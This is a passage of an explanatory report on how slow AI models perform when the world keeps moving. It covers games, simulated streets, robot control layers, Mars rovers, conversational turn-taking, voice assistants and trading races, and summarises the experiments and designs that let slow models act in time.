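| of which while the agent was acting | 3.31 | 6.38 |

The delay did not appear to hurt arrivals, but collisions were twelve times as frequent with the clock live, and 84% of them happened while the model was still choosing its next action. Collisions during the agent's own actions also nearly doubled, as expected if the models were acting on old images. The model with the fewest collisions was Inkling when the clock was paused and Claude Fable 5.1 when it was live.

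Forty collisions per trip may be fewer than forty separate accidents, because the simulator can count one long contact several times. Most contacts were with pedestrians. A collision with a vehicle ended the trip, and there were fewer of these with the clock live (17 in 288 trips) than with it paused (25). Only the live-run instructions included a warning that the world kept moving and advice to make shorter moves in busy places, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the clock.

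When Xu and colleagues raised the reasoning effort from the usual setting to the highest they tested, collisions rose from 40.7 to 62.0 per trip. Collisions during actions fell slightly, from 6.4 to 5.9, so the decisions may have improved, but the longer waits led to more collisions overall. Fable's latency rose from 5.8 to 51.9 seconds per decision, while the distance the agent moved along the route with each decision rose only from 1.69 to 1.88 metres.

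Latency accounted for 78% of the variation in collisions between the eight models. Latency multiplied by the number of decisions, which is roughly the total time spent deciding, accounted for 93%. A slow model can therefore reduce its risk by deciding less often. Inkling took 26 seconds per decision and Astra took 6.6, but Inkling made longer moves and needed only 39 decisions per trip, compared with Astra's 52. Averaged over quiet and crowded streets, both had about 22 collisions per trip. Eight models are too few to establish an exact relationship, and the latencies again include time added by the service through which each model ran.

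Some researchers avoid that problem by setting the delay themselves, so that it is the same on any hardware. In *When Delay Meets Drift* (2026), the simulator stops while a robot's control model computes, so the experimenters imitate a robot that keeps moving during the computation. Each new set of movements takes effect up to eight control steps after the observation, and the robot follows the previous set until then.

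### When the model can write a program

In the games and the simulated city, the model itself had to choose every action. In *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), AI agents could control a simulated robot directly, but they could also write a program to control it or train a separate controller. *Embodied First Exam* ran 54 tasks in two versions, one in which the simulation pauses between the agent's requests and one in which it keeps going. Most of these tasks involve moving objects or opponents, such as catching a ball or playing table tennis.

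| Agent's model | Solved with pauses | Solved live |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23 of 54 | 17 of 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10 of 54 | 4 of 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 15 of 54 | 5 of 54 |

All three did worse when the simulation kept running, and the share of tasks that none of eight agents solved rose from 50% to 63%. But Astra kept about three quarters of its successes, whereas GPT-6.1-sol kept only 3% of its score in Pan and colleagues' games. The comparison is loose because the models and tasks differ, but the freedom to write programs is a likely reason for the gap. In a sample of attempts that Wang and colleagues examined, 61% of those made with a paused simulation controlled the robot directly, checking the result of each short movement before choosing the next. When the simulation kept running, 97% used a program, and in most of these the program read the sensors and corrected the robot's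 movements by itself. The model could then think for many seconds while the program controlled the robot.

Each agent attempted each task only once, so a difference of a few tasks may be due to chance. All the robots were simulated. When the computer could not simulate a task fast enough, the live version ran slower than real time by a stated factor, which gave the agent extra time that it would not have with a real robot.

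## How can a slow model still act in time?

Once a model has written a control program for a robot, the robot can keep moving while the model thinks about something else. In other designs too, the slow model does not have to produce every action at the moment the robot needs it. These designs change what the robot does while it waits, or how much of the thinking has to happen during the wait, but not the model's speed.

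### A fast model that reads a slow model's reasoning

One approach is to run two language models at once. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, tested this in three games that they call the Real-Time Reasoning Gym. In Freeway the player crosses lanes of traffic, in Snake it collects apples that soon disappear, and in Overcooked it cooks soup with a partner who follows a separate script. Time is measured in tokens, and a game advances one step whenever the agent has had time to write a fixed number of them, from 32,000 at the lowest time pressure to 4,000 at the highest. If no action is ready, the player continues in the same direction or, in Overcooked, stands still.

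The agent AgileThinker gives its slow model a snapshot of the game and lets it reason without interruption. Near the end of every step, its fast model looks at the current state, reads whatever the slow model has written so far and chooses an action without waiting for it to finish.

In one game of Snake, the fast model on its own headed for the nearest apple and crashed three steps later. In AgileThinker, the slow model was still analysing a position two steps old, but it had already worked out that eating this apple at once would trap the snake and that the apple would still be there later. The fast model read this and turned towards a safer apple. The old analysis was still useful because the obstacles and apples change more slowly than the snake's head moves.

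On a scale from 0 to 1, the fast model's average score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.88 to 0.50. When Wen and colleagues cut the time per step from 32,000 tokens to 4,000, the slow model's score fell from 0.92 to 0.05 and AgileThinker's from 0.90 to 0.58. They also ran the games on an ordinary clock, with six minutes per step:

| Agent | Freeway | Snake | Overcooked |
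|---|---|---|---|
| Fast model alone | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Slow model alone | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Both together (AgileThinker) | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.89 |

During one six-minute step, the snake in the live games of Pan and colleagues would move about 540 times. Even the "fast" model in AgileThinker is slow by that standard. In Freeway, the agent did best when this model had about 5,000 tokens per step, which took nearly four minutes to write. The experiment supports the division of labour, but these two models could not have played Snake at its normal speed.

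The design also requires access to the slow model's reasoning as the model produces it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not provide that access, so the main experiments used models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

### Following a plan until it goes stale

A slow model can also save time by answering less often. In *Reflex First, Reflect Later*, Zheng, Mao and colleagues (2025) studied this using HAZARD, a simulated disaster in which an agent rescues objects from fire, flood or wind. The score is the share of the objects' total value that the agent saves.

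The researchers first changed the simulator so that the disaster continued while the agent was deciding. In the fire scenes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score dropped from 0.77 to 0.10. The model took an average of 13 seconds per decision across the three disasters. A simple rule-based agent with no delay scored 0.33 before the change and 0.35 after.

Zheng and colleagues then asked a language model for an ordered list of objects to rescue instead of one action at a time. The agent works through the list without consulting the model again, and keeps track of how far the situation has moved away from the one in which the model wrote it:

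staleness = a × time passed + b × the agent's own movement + c × changes in the objects + d × changes in the hazard

The weights a to d set how much each change matters, and valuable objects count for more. When the total reaches a threshold, the agent discards the list and asks for a new one. Meanwhile, a second language model checks in the background whether the current action still makes sense. In an example from a fire, the second model rejected the agent's action and sent the agent to a handbag worth five times as much as the other object in view.

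The best ordinary language-model agent saved 25% of the value, averaged over the three disasters. An agent with the list saved 40%, and adding the background checks raised this to 44%, so most of the improvement came from the list. The ordinary agent spent about half its time deciding and completed 11 actions per scene, while the agent with the list and the checks completed 25. The test was fairly narrow, with 25 scenes for each disaster, each set in a single room or outdoor area.

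The staleness score covers only what its designers chose to measure. If a door jams, all four terms may stay the same. The agent then depends on the background model to detect the jam, and that model is slow too.

### Robots with several layers of control

Humanoid robots need corrections much more often than a rescue plan does, so their makers combine controllers that run at different rates. Figure's *Helix* describes a system in which a model with 7 billion weights interprets camera images and the user's instructions seven to nine times a second and condenses the result into a set of numbers. A network with 80 million weights uses these numbers and newer images to send 200 commands a second to the arms, hands, head and torso, or between 22 and 29 for each update from the large model.

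The small network always works with slightly old output from the large one. Figure's engineers reproduced this lag during training by feeding the two networks inputs from different moments, set apart by the same delay as on the real robot. The small network could then learn to act on output as old as it would receive in use.

Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* adds a third layer for the whole body, a network with 10 million weights that handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second. A standing humanoid is unstable, like an upright pole, so this layer cannot wait for the large model. In the company's main demonstration, the robot unloads and reloads a dishwasher in four minutes, completing 61 actions without human help. Figure gives no success rate, so the demonstration shows that the arrangement can work but not how reliable it is.

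The lower layers can only pursue the goal they already have. If someone takes the bowl that the robot is reaching for, the fast network can follow the bowl with the hand, but only the large model can decide to fetch a plate instead. In Helix that decision can come within a fraction of a second, but a larger general-purpose model could take much longer. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (Dong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) puts a single call to such a model at up to tens of seconds, and the robot may spend all of that time on a goal that no longer makes sense.

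### Acting on one plan while computing the next

Many robot models produce a short sequence of movements, called a chunk, each time they run. In *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, Black, Galliker and Levine (2025) used a model that plans one second ahead in 50 steps of 20 milliseconds. In the usual method, the robot carries out half the chunk, stops while the model computes the next one, then continues. These pauses waste time, and a robot about to catch a ball cannot pause.

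Computing the next chunk while the robot carries out the current one removes the pauses, but the two chunks may not fit together. Suppose an arm is about to pass over an obstacle when the model starts planning, and the new chunk takes it under instead. By the time that chunk is ready, the arm is already rising. Switching to the new path makes the arm jerk, and averaging the two paths could send it straight into the obstacle.

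Black and colleagues solved this with real-time chunking, which resembles restoring a picture with a missing part. If the model needs d steps to compute a new chunk, the robot finishes the first d movements before that chunk is ready. The algorithm therefore copies those movements from the old chunk and fills in the rest to follow smoothly from them. The next few movements stay close to the old plan, later ones can depart further from it, and the last ones are entirely new.

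The researchers tested real-time chunking on a two-armed robot in 480 trials of tasks such as lighting a candle with a match, plugging in a network cable and folding laundry, including trials with added delays of 100 and 200 milliseconds. Real-time chunking got as much done per minute with the added delays as without them, while the method with pauses got steadily slower. Averaging successive chunks made the robot shake so violently that it triggered its safety stop. The extra calculation in real-time chunking raised the model's computing time from 76 to 97 milliseconds.

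This method works only if the delay is no longer than half the chunk, which is half a second for this robot. The movements planned for the delay are already over when a chunk arrives, and the robot needs at least as many more to carry out while the model computes the next chunk. A model that takes 19 seconds would have to plan at least 38 seconds of movement in advance. The robot also cannot react to anything that happens during the copied movements. That mattered little in these tasks, because shirts and dishes mostly stay where they are.

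*FutureRTC* (2026) reports an experiment that isolates the cause of the remaining losses. When a robot model received the camera image and the robot's position from the moment its movements would take effect, its success rate was the same at every delay. The losses therefore came from outdated information, not from computing while moving. A real robot doesn't have this information in advance, so FutureRTC predicts what the model would see, which takes about 3.6 milliseconds per run. This resembles the predictor feedback that engineers use for delayed control, and it has a similar weakness. It can predict how a movement already under way will continue, but not a new event such as a person coming through the door.

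### Many slow copies taking turns

Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference*, increased the number of actions by running several copies of a model. If each copy needs one second and a game accepts 60 actions a second, 60 copies that start one after another at equal intervals can supply an action for every frame. In general:

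copies needed = seconds per answer × actions per second

Each action is still based on a view that is one second old. The copies raise throughput and leave latency unchanged.

Riemer and colleagues separate two kinds of loss that staggering affects differently. The first is inaction. A single copy that needs ten frames to answer chooses an action on only one frame in ten, and the game applies a default action on the other nine. Enough staggered copies remove this loss completely. The second is the loss from acting on old information, which staggering cannot remove. In their worst-case analysis, it grows in proportion to

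1 − p^k

where k is the number of steps that pass during the computation. The number p measures how predictable the game is: it is the probability of the most likely next state, taken in the situation where that state is hardest to guess. In a fully predictable game p is 1, and the loss is zero however slow the model is. If p is 0.99, the expression is 0.45 for a delay of 60 steps and 0.998 for 600.

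The experiments fit this analysis. In Tetris at normal speed, a single copy of a model with a million or more weights played no better than random, while staggered copies of much larger models, with up to a billion weights, did far better. In the Atari game Krull, which is quite predictable, agents beat the human score despite considerable delay. In Boxing, where the opponent moves erratically, delayed agents struggled to reach human level.

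The hardware needed grows in proportion to the delay. Riemer and colleagues gave each copy its own processor core, so a model that takes 19 seconds per action would need 1,140 copies, and as many cores, to act 60 times a second. Each copy also starts work before the copies ahead of it have issued their commands, so it lacks the complete record of recent commands that a controller needs to predict the present from old data.

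### A slow teacher and a fast player

A slow model can do some of its thinking before the task begins. GPT-6.1-sol is a strong model, but it failed in Pan and colleagues' live games because it took 19 seconds to answer. They also used it to coach the much faster Jev, a method they named TORSI, for two-timescale offline recursive self-improvement.

Jev first plays a set of practice games live. GPT-6.1-sol, the teacher, studies the records, restarts the games from saved positions with the clock paused or slowed, and tries other moves. It then writes short instructions based on what it finds, such as a reminder to release Mario's jump button before starting another jump. Jev tries a draft in live play, and the teacher revises it. The new instructions replace the old ones only if they raise Jev's score on a separate set of games. In the final test, Jev plays with the instructions but without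 help from the teacher.

One round of coaching raised Jev's average test score from 13.51 to 19.35, and a second raised it to 24.19, with gains in all six games. Jev had averaged 28.3 with the clock paused and no coaching, so coaching recovered most of the points it had lost under the live clock. In Mario, however, the second-round instructions lowered the score in the checking games from 32.5 to 22.4, so Jev kept the earlier version.

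The teacher could not write good advice just by reading about Jev's failures. Without any practice, one round left Jev's score at 13.08. The score was 14.14 when only the teacher practised, 13.07 when only Jev did, and 19.35 when both did. The comparison is rough because the amount of practice differed between these versions. Both kinds of practice are plausibly useful, since the teacher's trials show which moves would have worked and Jev's show whether a player with half a second to decide can follow the advice.

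Other fast models also benefited from Jev's instructions. StartLux 4B's average score doubled from 12.22 to 25.05, although about four fifths of that gain came from a single game, Temple. The larger StartLux 27B improved from 16.62 to 20.43 overall but got worse at Tetris.

All these tests used the same kinds of game for coaching and scoring. The method also depends on restarting a situation to see what else could have happened, which is easy in a video game but impossible after a real car crash. A sufficiently accurate simulator could replace the saved positions.

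### Learning to reason under a live clock

A model can also learn to manage its own time. Reasoning models usually train on tasks that wait for them, so they never learn that a late answer can be worthless. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained a language model with 4 billion weights on Snake and on Frogger, in which a frog crosses a busy road. They made three changes to ordinary training:

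- The games kept moving while the model reasoned.
- The model received each new state of the game in the middle of its reasoning, instead of only after it had acted.
- The time pressure rose gradually. Training began with 1,600 tokens per step of the game. To reach a target of 100 tokens, the schedule cut the time by about 16% after every 40 rounds of training.

The table gives the share of available reward that the model earned in Snake as the experimenters added the changes one by one. The last column is for a version of the game that the model wasn't trained on.

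| Training | 200 tokens per step | 100 tokens | 50 tokens | New version, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paused games | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Live games | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| + new states during reasoning | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| + gradually rising pressure | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.73 |

At 100 tokens per step, the full method raised the score from 0.03 to 0.90. Live training accounted for more than half of the gain, and the gradual schedule for most of the rest. Seeing new states during reasoning helped a lot at 200 tokens, but hardly at all at 100 until the experimenters added the schedule. Because they added the changes in only one order, the table does not show how much the schedule would achieve without the other two.

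An analysis of failures in Frogger shows that the fully trained model had learned to take longer over a decision when the frog was safe and to move quickly when it was not. In an unfamiliar version with 50 tokens per step, it won 69% of its games, lost 19% by moving too late and lost 12% through bad moves. The model from paused training lost every game because a car hit the frog before the frog moved. A model with a fixed limit on its reasoning always moved in time, but lost 76% of its games through bad moves.

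Schneider and colleagues also tried AgileThinker with the same small model. Averaged over all time pressures, it earned 18% of the reward on unfamiliar tasks, compared with 83% for their own method. This result is consistent with AgileThinker's earlier success. The longest step here was 400 tokens, a tenth of the shortest that Wen and colleagues used, which may have left the fast half of the pair too little time to use the slow half's reasoning.

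The gradual schedule requires trainers to control the speed of the world, which they can do in a game but not on a street. The experiments also measured time in tokens, used one small model and covered only two simple games. Larger models may learn the same skill, but these results do not show that they would.

### Operators on Earth and machines on Mars

Engineers faced a similar problem long before language models, when people controlled machines from far away. In the 1960s William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan of MIT studied operators who moved a remote mechanical hand and saw the result only after a delay. The operators adopted a move-and-wait strategy: they made a movement, waited to see where the hand had gone, and then made the next one. This prevents the growing overcorrections that delayed feedback can cause. The price is roughly

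total time = time without delay + number of waits × delay

Suppose a task takes 15 movements and one minute without delay. A signal takes about 2.6 seconds to travel from Earth to the Moon and back, so the task takes about 99 seconds if each movement is followed by a wait for one round trip. With a 20-minute round trip to Mars, it takes about five hours. This strategy works only if the scene stays the same during each wait.

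An AI model that takes 19 seconds to answer causes the same delay as an operator more than seven times as far away as the Moon. Dong and colleagues give nearly the same formula for robots that consult a large model, in which the waiting time is the number of calls multiplied by the time per call, including tools and the network. They cite trials on a humanoid robot in which one manipulation attempt with GPT-6 Astra took over an hour, and the robot spent about 90% of that time waiting for the model.

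Ferrell and Sheridan proposed supervisory control, in which the operator sends a goal such as "grasp the block" and a computer next to the machine carries it out with its own sensors. The operator waits fewer times, though each delay is as long as before. If three goals replace the 15 movements, the Mars task takes about an hour instead of five. Consulting an AI model less often can also help. In a test reported by Dong and colleagues, a large model reviewed every fourth action of a robot instead of every action. This used 63% fewer tokens, and the robot succeeded more often.

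Mars rovers combine slow planning on Earth with faster decisions on board. A radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to travel from Mars to Earth, so nobody on Earth can steer a rover in real time. People normally plan a day's work in advance, and NASA's Perseverance rover uses its own cameras and computer to avoid rocks along the route. The computer has time to do this because the rover moves at about 4 centimetres a second at most and the rocks don't move.

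NASA reported in January 2026 that its Mars rover Perseverance had completed two drives in December 2025, of 210 and 246 metres, along routes planned on Earth by Anthropic's AI model Claude. Claude examined images and slope data from orbit, identified hazards such as boulders and sand ripples, and proposed a series of points for the rover to drive through. Engineers tested the commands on a simulated copy of the rover before sending them. The planning and checking did not have to be fast, because the rover was not moving in the meantime.

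Landing on Mars leaves no time for exchanges with Earth. Perseverance took about seven minutes to descend through the atmosphere in 2021, but its signals took about eleven minutes to reach Earth, so the descent was over before engineers learned that it had begun. They had spent years preparing for it and had made a map that the lander compared with its own pictures to choose a safe spot.

### What has to happen on the spot

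The lander shows how much urgent work a slow mind can do in advance. Whether it can do a particular piece depends on when the necessary information arrives:

time when the information is available + time to compute the answer ≤ time when the machine needs the answer

A route over mapped ground passes this test easily, as does a decision, made before any fire starts, about which objects to save first from a house. General rules, such as how to use Mario's jump button, also pass because they do not depend on the current position. A correction to the robot's balance fails because it depends on how the robot was leaning a few milliseconds ago. A fast controller has to make that correction, but a slow model can build and train the controller in advance.

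When information will arrive too late for a slow model to work out a response, the model can sometimes prepare an answer for every possibility in advance. This works if there are few possibilities. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 combinations, and a model that needs 19 seconds for each could cover them all in about five and a half hours. Thirty such facts give more than a billion combinations, which would take nearly 650 years. General instructions reduce the work by covering many cases at once, but they can be wrong for a case that their author did not imagine.

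In a new kind of emergency, the facts arrive late and no one has prepared an answer, so the remaining option is to gain time. Dong and colleagues describe a method in which a fast detector on the robot detects an anomaly and passes it to a slow model. While the model reasons, the robot makes only movements from which it can still reach a safe state. In one such system, GPT-4 took almost 19 seconds on average to assess an anomaly. Dong and colleagues also say that designers rarely specify whether a robot should hold still, carry on or retreat while it waits for the model.

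Gaining time works only if the detector recognises the danger and a safe state exists. A rover can stop for a day, and a delivery robot can usually wait at the side of a pavement. A car that meets thick smoke can also stop, which is the right response to most things a driver does not understand. But if the smoke comes from a forest fire moving towards the road, stopping is wrong, and the fast part of the system has to determine this without waiting for the slow part.

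## What does a slow answer cost when people or rivals are waiting?

In conversation and in competition, another person or machine sets the pace. Someone who waits too long for an assistant's reply may be annoyed or lose their train of thought, but they usually still get the reply. When two buyers compete for the same bargain, the slower one misses it entirely.

### The rhythm of conversation

People leave very little silence between turns in conversation. *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (2009) compared ten languages, from those of small indigenous communities to major world languages, and found that speakers of all ten avoided both talking over each other and leaving gaps. *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations* reports that answers to yes-or-no questions came after 208 milliseconds on average, with language averages ranging from 7 milliseconds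 for Japanese to 469 for Danish. A later study of 24 languages, cited in *Human turn-taking development*, found an average gap of 59 milliseconds.

These gaps are too short for a person to hear the end of a sentence and then think of a reply. Preparing even a single word takes at least 600 milliseconds, according to *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* (Levinson and Torreira, 2015). Recognising that the other person has gone silent takes about 200. People must therefore start composing their answer while the other person is still talking, and predict when the sentence will end.

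After about 600 or 700 milliseconds of silence, listeners start to suspect that the answer will be unwelcome. In one recorded telephone call, a man asked whether someone would be in the office on Monday, heard nothing for two seconds and answered his own question with "Probably not." A voice assistant that takes two seconds to respond may therefore lead people to expect a no, even when the answer is yes.

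Spoken conversation therefore tolerates very little slowness. A gap of 700 milliseconds is only about three and a half times the usual one.

### How long computer users will wait

In *Response time in man-computer conversational transactions*, Miller (1968) proposed limits on how long people at a keyboard should wait for 17 kinds of computer response. A key press should produce a visible or audible effect within 0.1 seconds, and a routine request should get a reply within 2 seconds. Loading a program could take 15 seconds, or at most a minute.

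Miller, a behavioural scientist at IBM, argued that the harm from waiting grows in sudden jumps. Once a user's attention has wandered, a ten-second delay may be no better than a five-minute one. Delays also do less harm after closure, the sense of having completed a step. Someone who has just dialled a telephone number can wait more easily than someone still holding the number in memory.

Web designers still use similar limits: 0.1 seconds for a response that feels instantaneous, one second for an unbroken train of thought and ten seconds for keeping the user's attention. In *Magic numbers*, Dubuc (2018) traced these limits to Miller's paper and found no experiment behind them. Miller had called them "best calculated guesses" and asked for tests. Dubuc cites a later experiment in which 20 students used a mouse with an artificial delay. The shortest delay they could notice ranged from 34 to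 137 milliseconds, with a mean of 65. The limits are reasonable as orders of magnitude, but people differ too much for any of them to be a sharp boundary.

Even small delays can change what people do. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which an extra half-second of delay per action made people explore less of a dataset and learn less from it. It also reports that web search users notice delays above about one second and prefer the page that loads faster, even when the content is identical. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) reports a test of talking virtual characters in which 57% of the 54 participants favoured a character that replied after 1.5 seconds, and 61% disliked one that took 6.5 seconds. If speed had made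 no difference, each figure would have been about a third.

Tan and colleagues' own experiment gave a different result. They asked 240 people to write or give advice with the help of GPT-4o, and held back the first word of every reply for 2, 9 or 20 seconds. The delay had no significant effect on how many prompts people sent. People who waited 2 seconds rated the replies 5.76 for thoughtfulness on a seven-point scale, compared with 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. Of the participants who noticed a delay, 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking.

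This is good evidence that people can tolerate a 20-second wait, but not that they would choose one. Each participant experienced only one delay, was paid for taking part and had no faster assistant to use.

### Voice models that listen while they talk

Voice models have to meet the stricter standard of speech. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how long they take to produce their first sound, and how many spoken reasoning questions they answer correctly. Its *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* gave these results in December 2026:

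| Model | Time to first sound | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Raon SpeechChat | 0.04 s | 57.5% |
| Gemini 4 Live, high effort | 0.39 s | 98.3% |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 0.81 s | 98.5% |
| GPT-Live-1 with Astra | 1.34 s | 90.1% |
| StepAudio 3 Realtime | 8.83 s | 99.7% |

Gemini 4 Live responds with close to human timing and loses little accuracy by doing so. Most of the models on the list take between half a second and two seconds to respond. *Ultra Instinct* compares talking to a model that lags by half a second to one second with phoning a friend on a poor connection.

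Part of the delay in many systems comes from a turn detector, a program that decides when the user has finished. A simple detector waits for a fixed period of silence, so that

reply delay = silence the detector waits for + time to compute the first sound + network delay

Voice systems often use a detector that waits for half a second of silence before the model starts to work, which is already longer than the usual gap between human speakers. A shorter wait causes interruptions, because people also pause before they have finished speaking. *People Making Conversation* (Bastani and Modarressi, 2026) tested voice systems on recordings of real conversations, at pauses after which the speaker carried on. The median pause lasted 0.97 seconds, much longer than a normal gap between speakers. With the detector set to 0.3 seconds, OpenAI's GPT Realtime spoke during 26% of the pauses. With the detector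 set to half a second, it spoke during 17%, and in most of the other cases it started talking after the person had resumed.

A full-duplex model has no such detector. It listens while it talks, and continually chooses whether to speak, stay silent or say "mhm". Such a model can reply quickly. *DuplexSLA* (2026) reports a response time of about 0.3 seconds for its own full-duplex model, against 0.83 to 1.57 seconds for commercial services. But the model also has to choose the right moment to speak. The two full-duplex models in Bastani and Modarressi's test, PersonaPlex and Moshi, were the only systems that regularly stayed silent when the person had just paused, and they did so only 22% and 39% of the time.

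Low latency can be a sign that a system replies when it shouldn't. *Neither Silence nor Overlap Is Failure* (2026) ranked Moshi second among eleven systems under a simple scoring method that rewarded its 0.26-second replies, but tenth when the scoring took account of whether a reply was appropriate at that moment.

Delay can also hide bad timing. *InteractionBench* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave OpenAI's full-duplex GPT-Live 86% for timing, measured at the user's end. Subtracting a delivery delay of about 1.5 seconds lowered the score to 56%, because many replies had started too early and the delay had moved them to a more suitable moment. A faster connection alone could therefore make more of the model's replies reach the user too early.

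Artificial Analysis had people hold live conversations with pairs of unnamed voice models, and reported in *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026) that faster models were generally more popular. But speed does not fully determine which models people prefer. In the December results, Gemini 4 Live has a preference score of 949, while the high-effort version of the older Gemini 3.1 Flash Live has 1,063 despite taking almost three seconds to start. The most popular model, a quicker version of Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, completed only 74% of the tasks that required an action such as ordering food, compared with 95% for Grok Voice 3.0.

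### Long tasks in the background

Some requests need a web search or long reasoning, which no voice model can finish in a fifth of a second. One remedy is to fill the silence. In *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026), the voice model Ultravox usually said something like "Let me check on that" before using a tool. It spoke sooner than most of its competitors but didn't start the work until it had finished the sentence. It took 8.4 seconds per task, twice as long as the fastest system, and interrupted users 48% of the time.

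According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live*, GPT-Live passes hard questions to a slower, more capable model and keeps talking with the user until the result arrives.

If the work takes minutes or hours, the user can leave and do something else. The cost of the delay then stops growing with its length:

time the user loses = the wait, or the time lost in switching to other work and back, whichever is smaller

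Suppose switching tasks takes two minutes. A user who waits 30 seconds for each of twenty replies loses ten minutes, because each wait is too short to use. With a single ten-hour job, the user loses only two minutes, provided that nobody needs the result sooner and the machine needs no guidance while it runs. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, only five people said they had used the delays productively, and all of them had nine-second waits.

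### When the first answer takes the prize

Every second saved helps a person who is waiting, but in a race, saving a second helps only if it changes the order of arrival.

Suppose a dealer puts 100 used items on sale one at a time at a fixed price, and each goes to the first bidder. Half are bargains that earn the buyer £100, and half are duds that lose the buyer £100. A fast bidder decides in one second and judges 80% of the items correctly, while a slow bidder takes three seconds and judges 90% correctly.

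The fast bidder buys 40 of the bargains and 10 of the duds, and earns £3,000. That leaves 10 bargains and 40 duds. If the two bidders' mistakes are independent, the slow bidder buys nine of those bargains and four of the duds, and earns £500. The slow bidder is the better judge but earns a sixth as much, partly because the fast bidder has already bought most of the bargains.

Cutting the slow bidder's time from 3 seconds to 1.1 doesn't change its earnings, but cutting it to 0.9 raises them to £4,000, because the bidder then has first choice of everything.

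Bidding faster earns more money only if the decisions are good enough. If the fast bidder were right less than about 63% of the time, it would earn less than its slower rival, and below 50% it would lose money.

### Trading and fighting with language models

In *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for the best compromise between speed and judgement in two competitive tests. They used versions of the language model Qwen2.5 with 1.5 to 14 billion weights. Larger versions generally decide better but take longer. They also varied the precision, the number of bits the computer uses for each number in its calculations. Going from 16 bits to 8 makes a model faster with almost no loss of quality, while 4 bits is faster still but often ruins the answers. Their method, FPX, uses 4 bits in the layers where this does the least harm and 8 bits in the rest.

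The first test simulated trading in Nvidia and Amazon shares, using prices from 5 August 2024. When a large enough gap opened between buying and selling prices, each model decided whether to trade, and the simulated exchange gave faster models better prices. In the second test, the models fought one another in the video game *Street Fighter* and earned ratings based on their wins.

| Test | Weights | Average bits | Latency | Result |
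|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | 14 billion | 7.2 | 713 ms | 26.5% gain |
| Trading | 14 billion | 8 | 801 ms | 23.1% gain |
| Trading | 14 billion | 16 | 1,302 ms | 17.2% gain |
| Trading | 7 billion | 16 | 619 ms | 3.3% loss |
| Trading | 7 billion | 8 | 394 ms | 12.9% loss |
| Fighting | 3 billion | 6.8 | 195 ms | rating 5.99 |
| Fighting | 7 billion | 7.2 | 354 ms | rating 2.33 |
| Fighting | 3 billion | 16 | 349 ms | rating 0.25 |
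| Fighting | 1.5 billion | 8 | 142 ms | rating −1.25 |

The largest model performed best at trading, with a fifth of its layers reduced to 4 bits. The 7-billion-parameter model was faster but lost money, and Kang and colleagues suggest that speeding up a model that trades badly only increases its losses. Late trades in this simulation still went through at a worse price, so slow models were penalized less than they would be in a real race.

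In *Street Fighter* a much smaller model won. The game accepts only about five actions a second, so responding in less than 200 milliseconds brings no further benefit. The 3-billion-parameter model, at 195 milliseconds, was just fast enough, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model was faster than the game could use and made worse decisions. Too much compression was just as harmful. The 3-billion-parameter model won 80% of its matches against its own 16-bit version when 30% of its layers were at 4 bits, but only 12.5% when 60% were. *StreamDecisionBench* (2026) found a similar limit when it removed a model's reasoning. The model answered 1.13 seconds sooner, but its accuracy without time pressure fell by 46 percentage points.

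The exact optimum in each test is less certain than the general pattern. The trading results come from two shares on one day, and Kang and colleagues reported the best compression setting they found for each model. Over 40 matches, a win rate of 80% is three more wins than the 72.5% that the 3-billion-parameter model achieved running entirely at 8 bits, a difference that could easily be luck.

### Races on stock exchanges

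On real exchanges, 713 milliseconds is far too slow for some trades. Suppose the price of a contract on American shares jumps in Chicago. Offers elsewhere to sell related shares at the old price are now too cheap, so fast traders rush to accept them while the firms that made them rush to cancel. The exchange processes messages one at a time, so the outcome depends on whose message arrives first.

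Ordinary market data do not show these races because they leave out the losers' messages. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used the London Stock Exchange's records of all messages over 43 trading days in 2015, including failed attempts to buy, sell or cancel. It found about 537 races a day for each share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, or roughly one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the loser's message had reached the exchange first, but small random delays inside the exchange's computers reversed the order.

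The average race was worth about £2, but races made up 22% of the trading volume in these shares. Six firms won 82% of the races. Extrapolating from London, Aquilina and colleagues estimate that such races are worth about $5 billion a year on stock markets worldwide, or from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how they define a race.

The best trading model in Kang and colleagues' test would be too slow to take part in the race itself, because its decision would take at least 70,000 times as long as the typical margin of victory.

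An exchange can also make tiny differences in speed matter less by running frequent batch auctions, which collect orders for a short period and then process them together. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that a market design that eliminated these races would reduce investors' cost of trading by 17%, because firms that offer to trade would no longer have to charge for the risk of being too slow to cancel their offers.

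The same change would help the slow bidder in the used-goods sale. If the dealer waited five seconds and drew lots among everyone who wanted the item, the slow bidder would earn £2,250 on average and the fast one £1,250.

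## What makes a model slow, and can more hardware make it faster?

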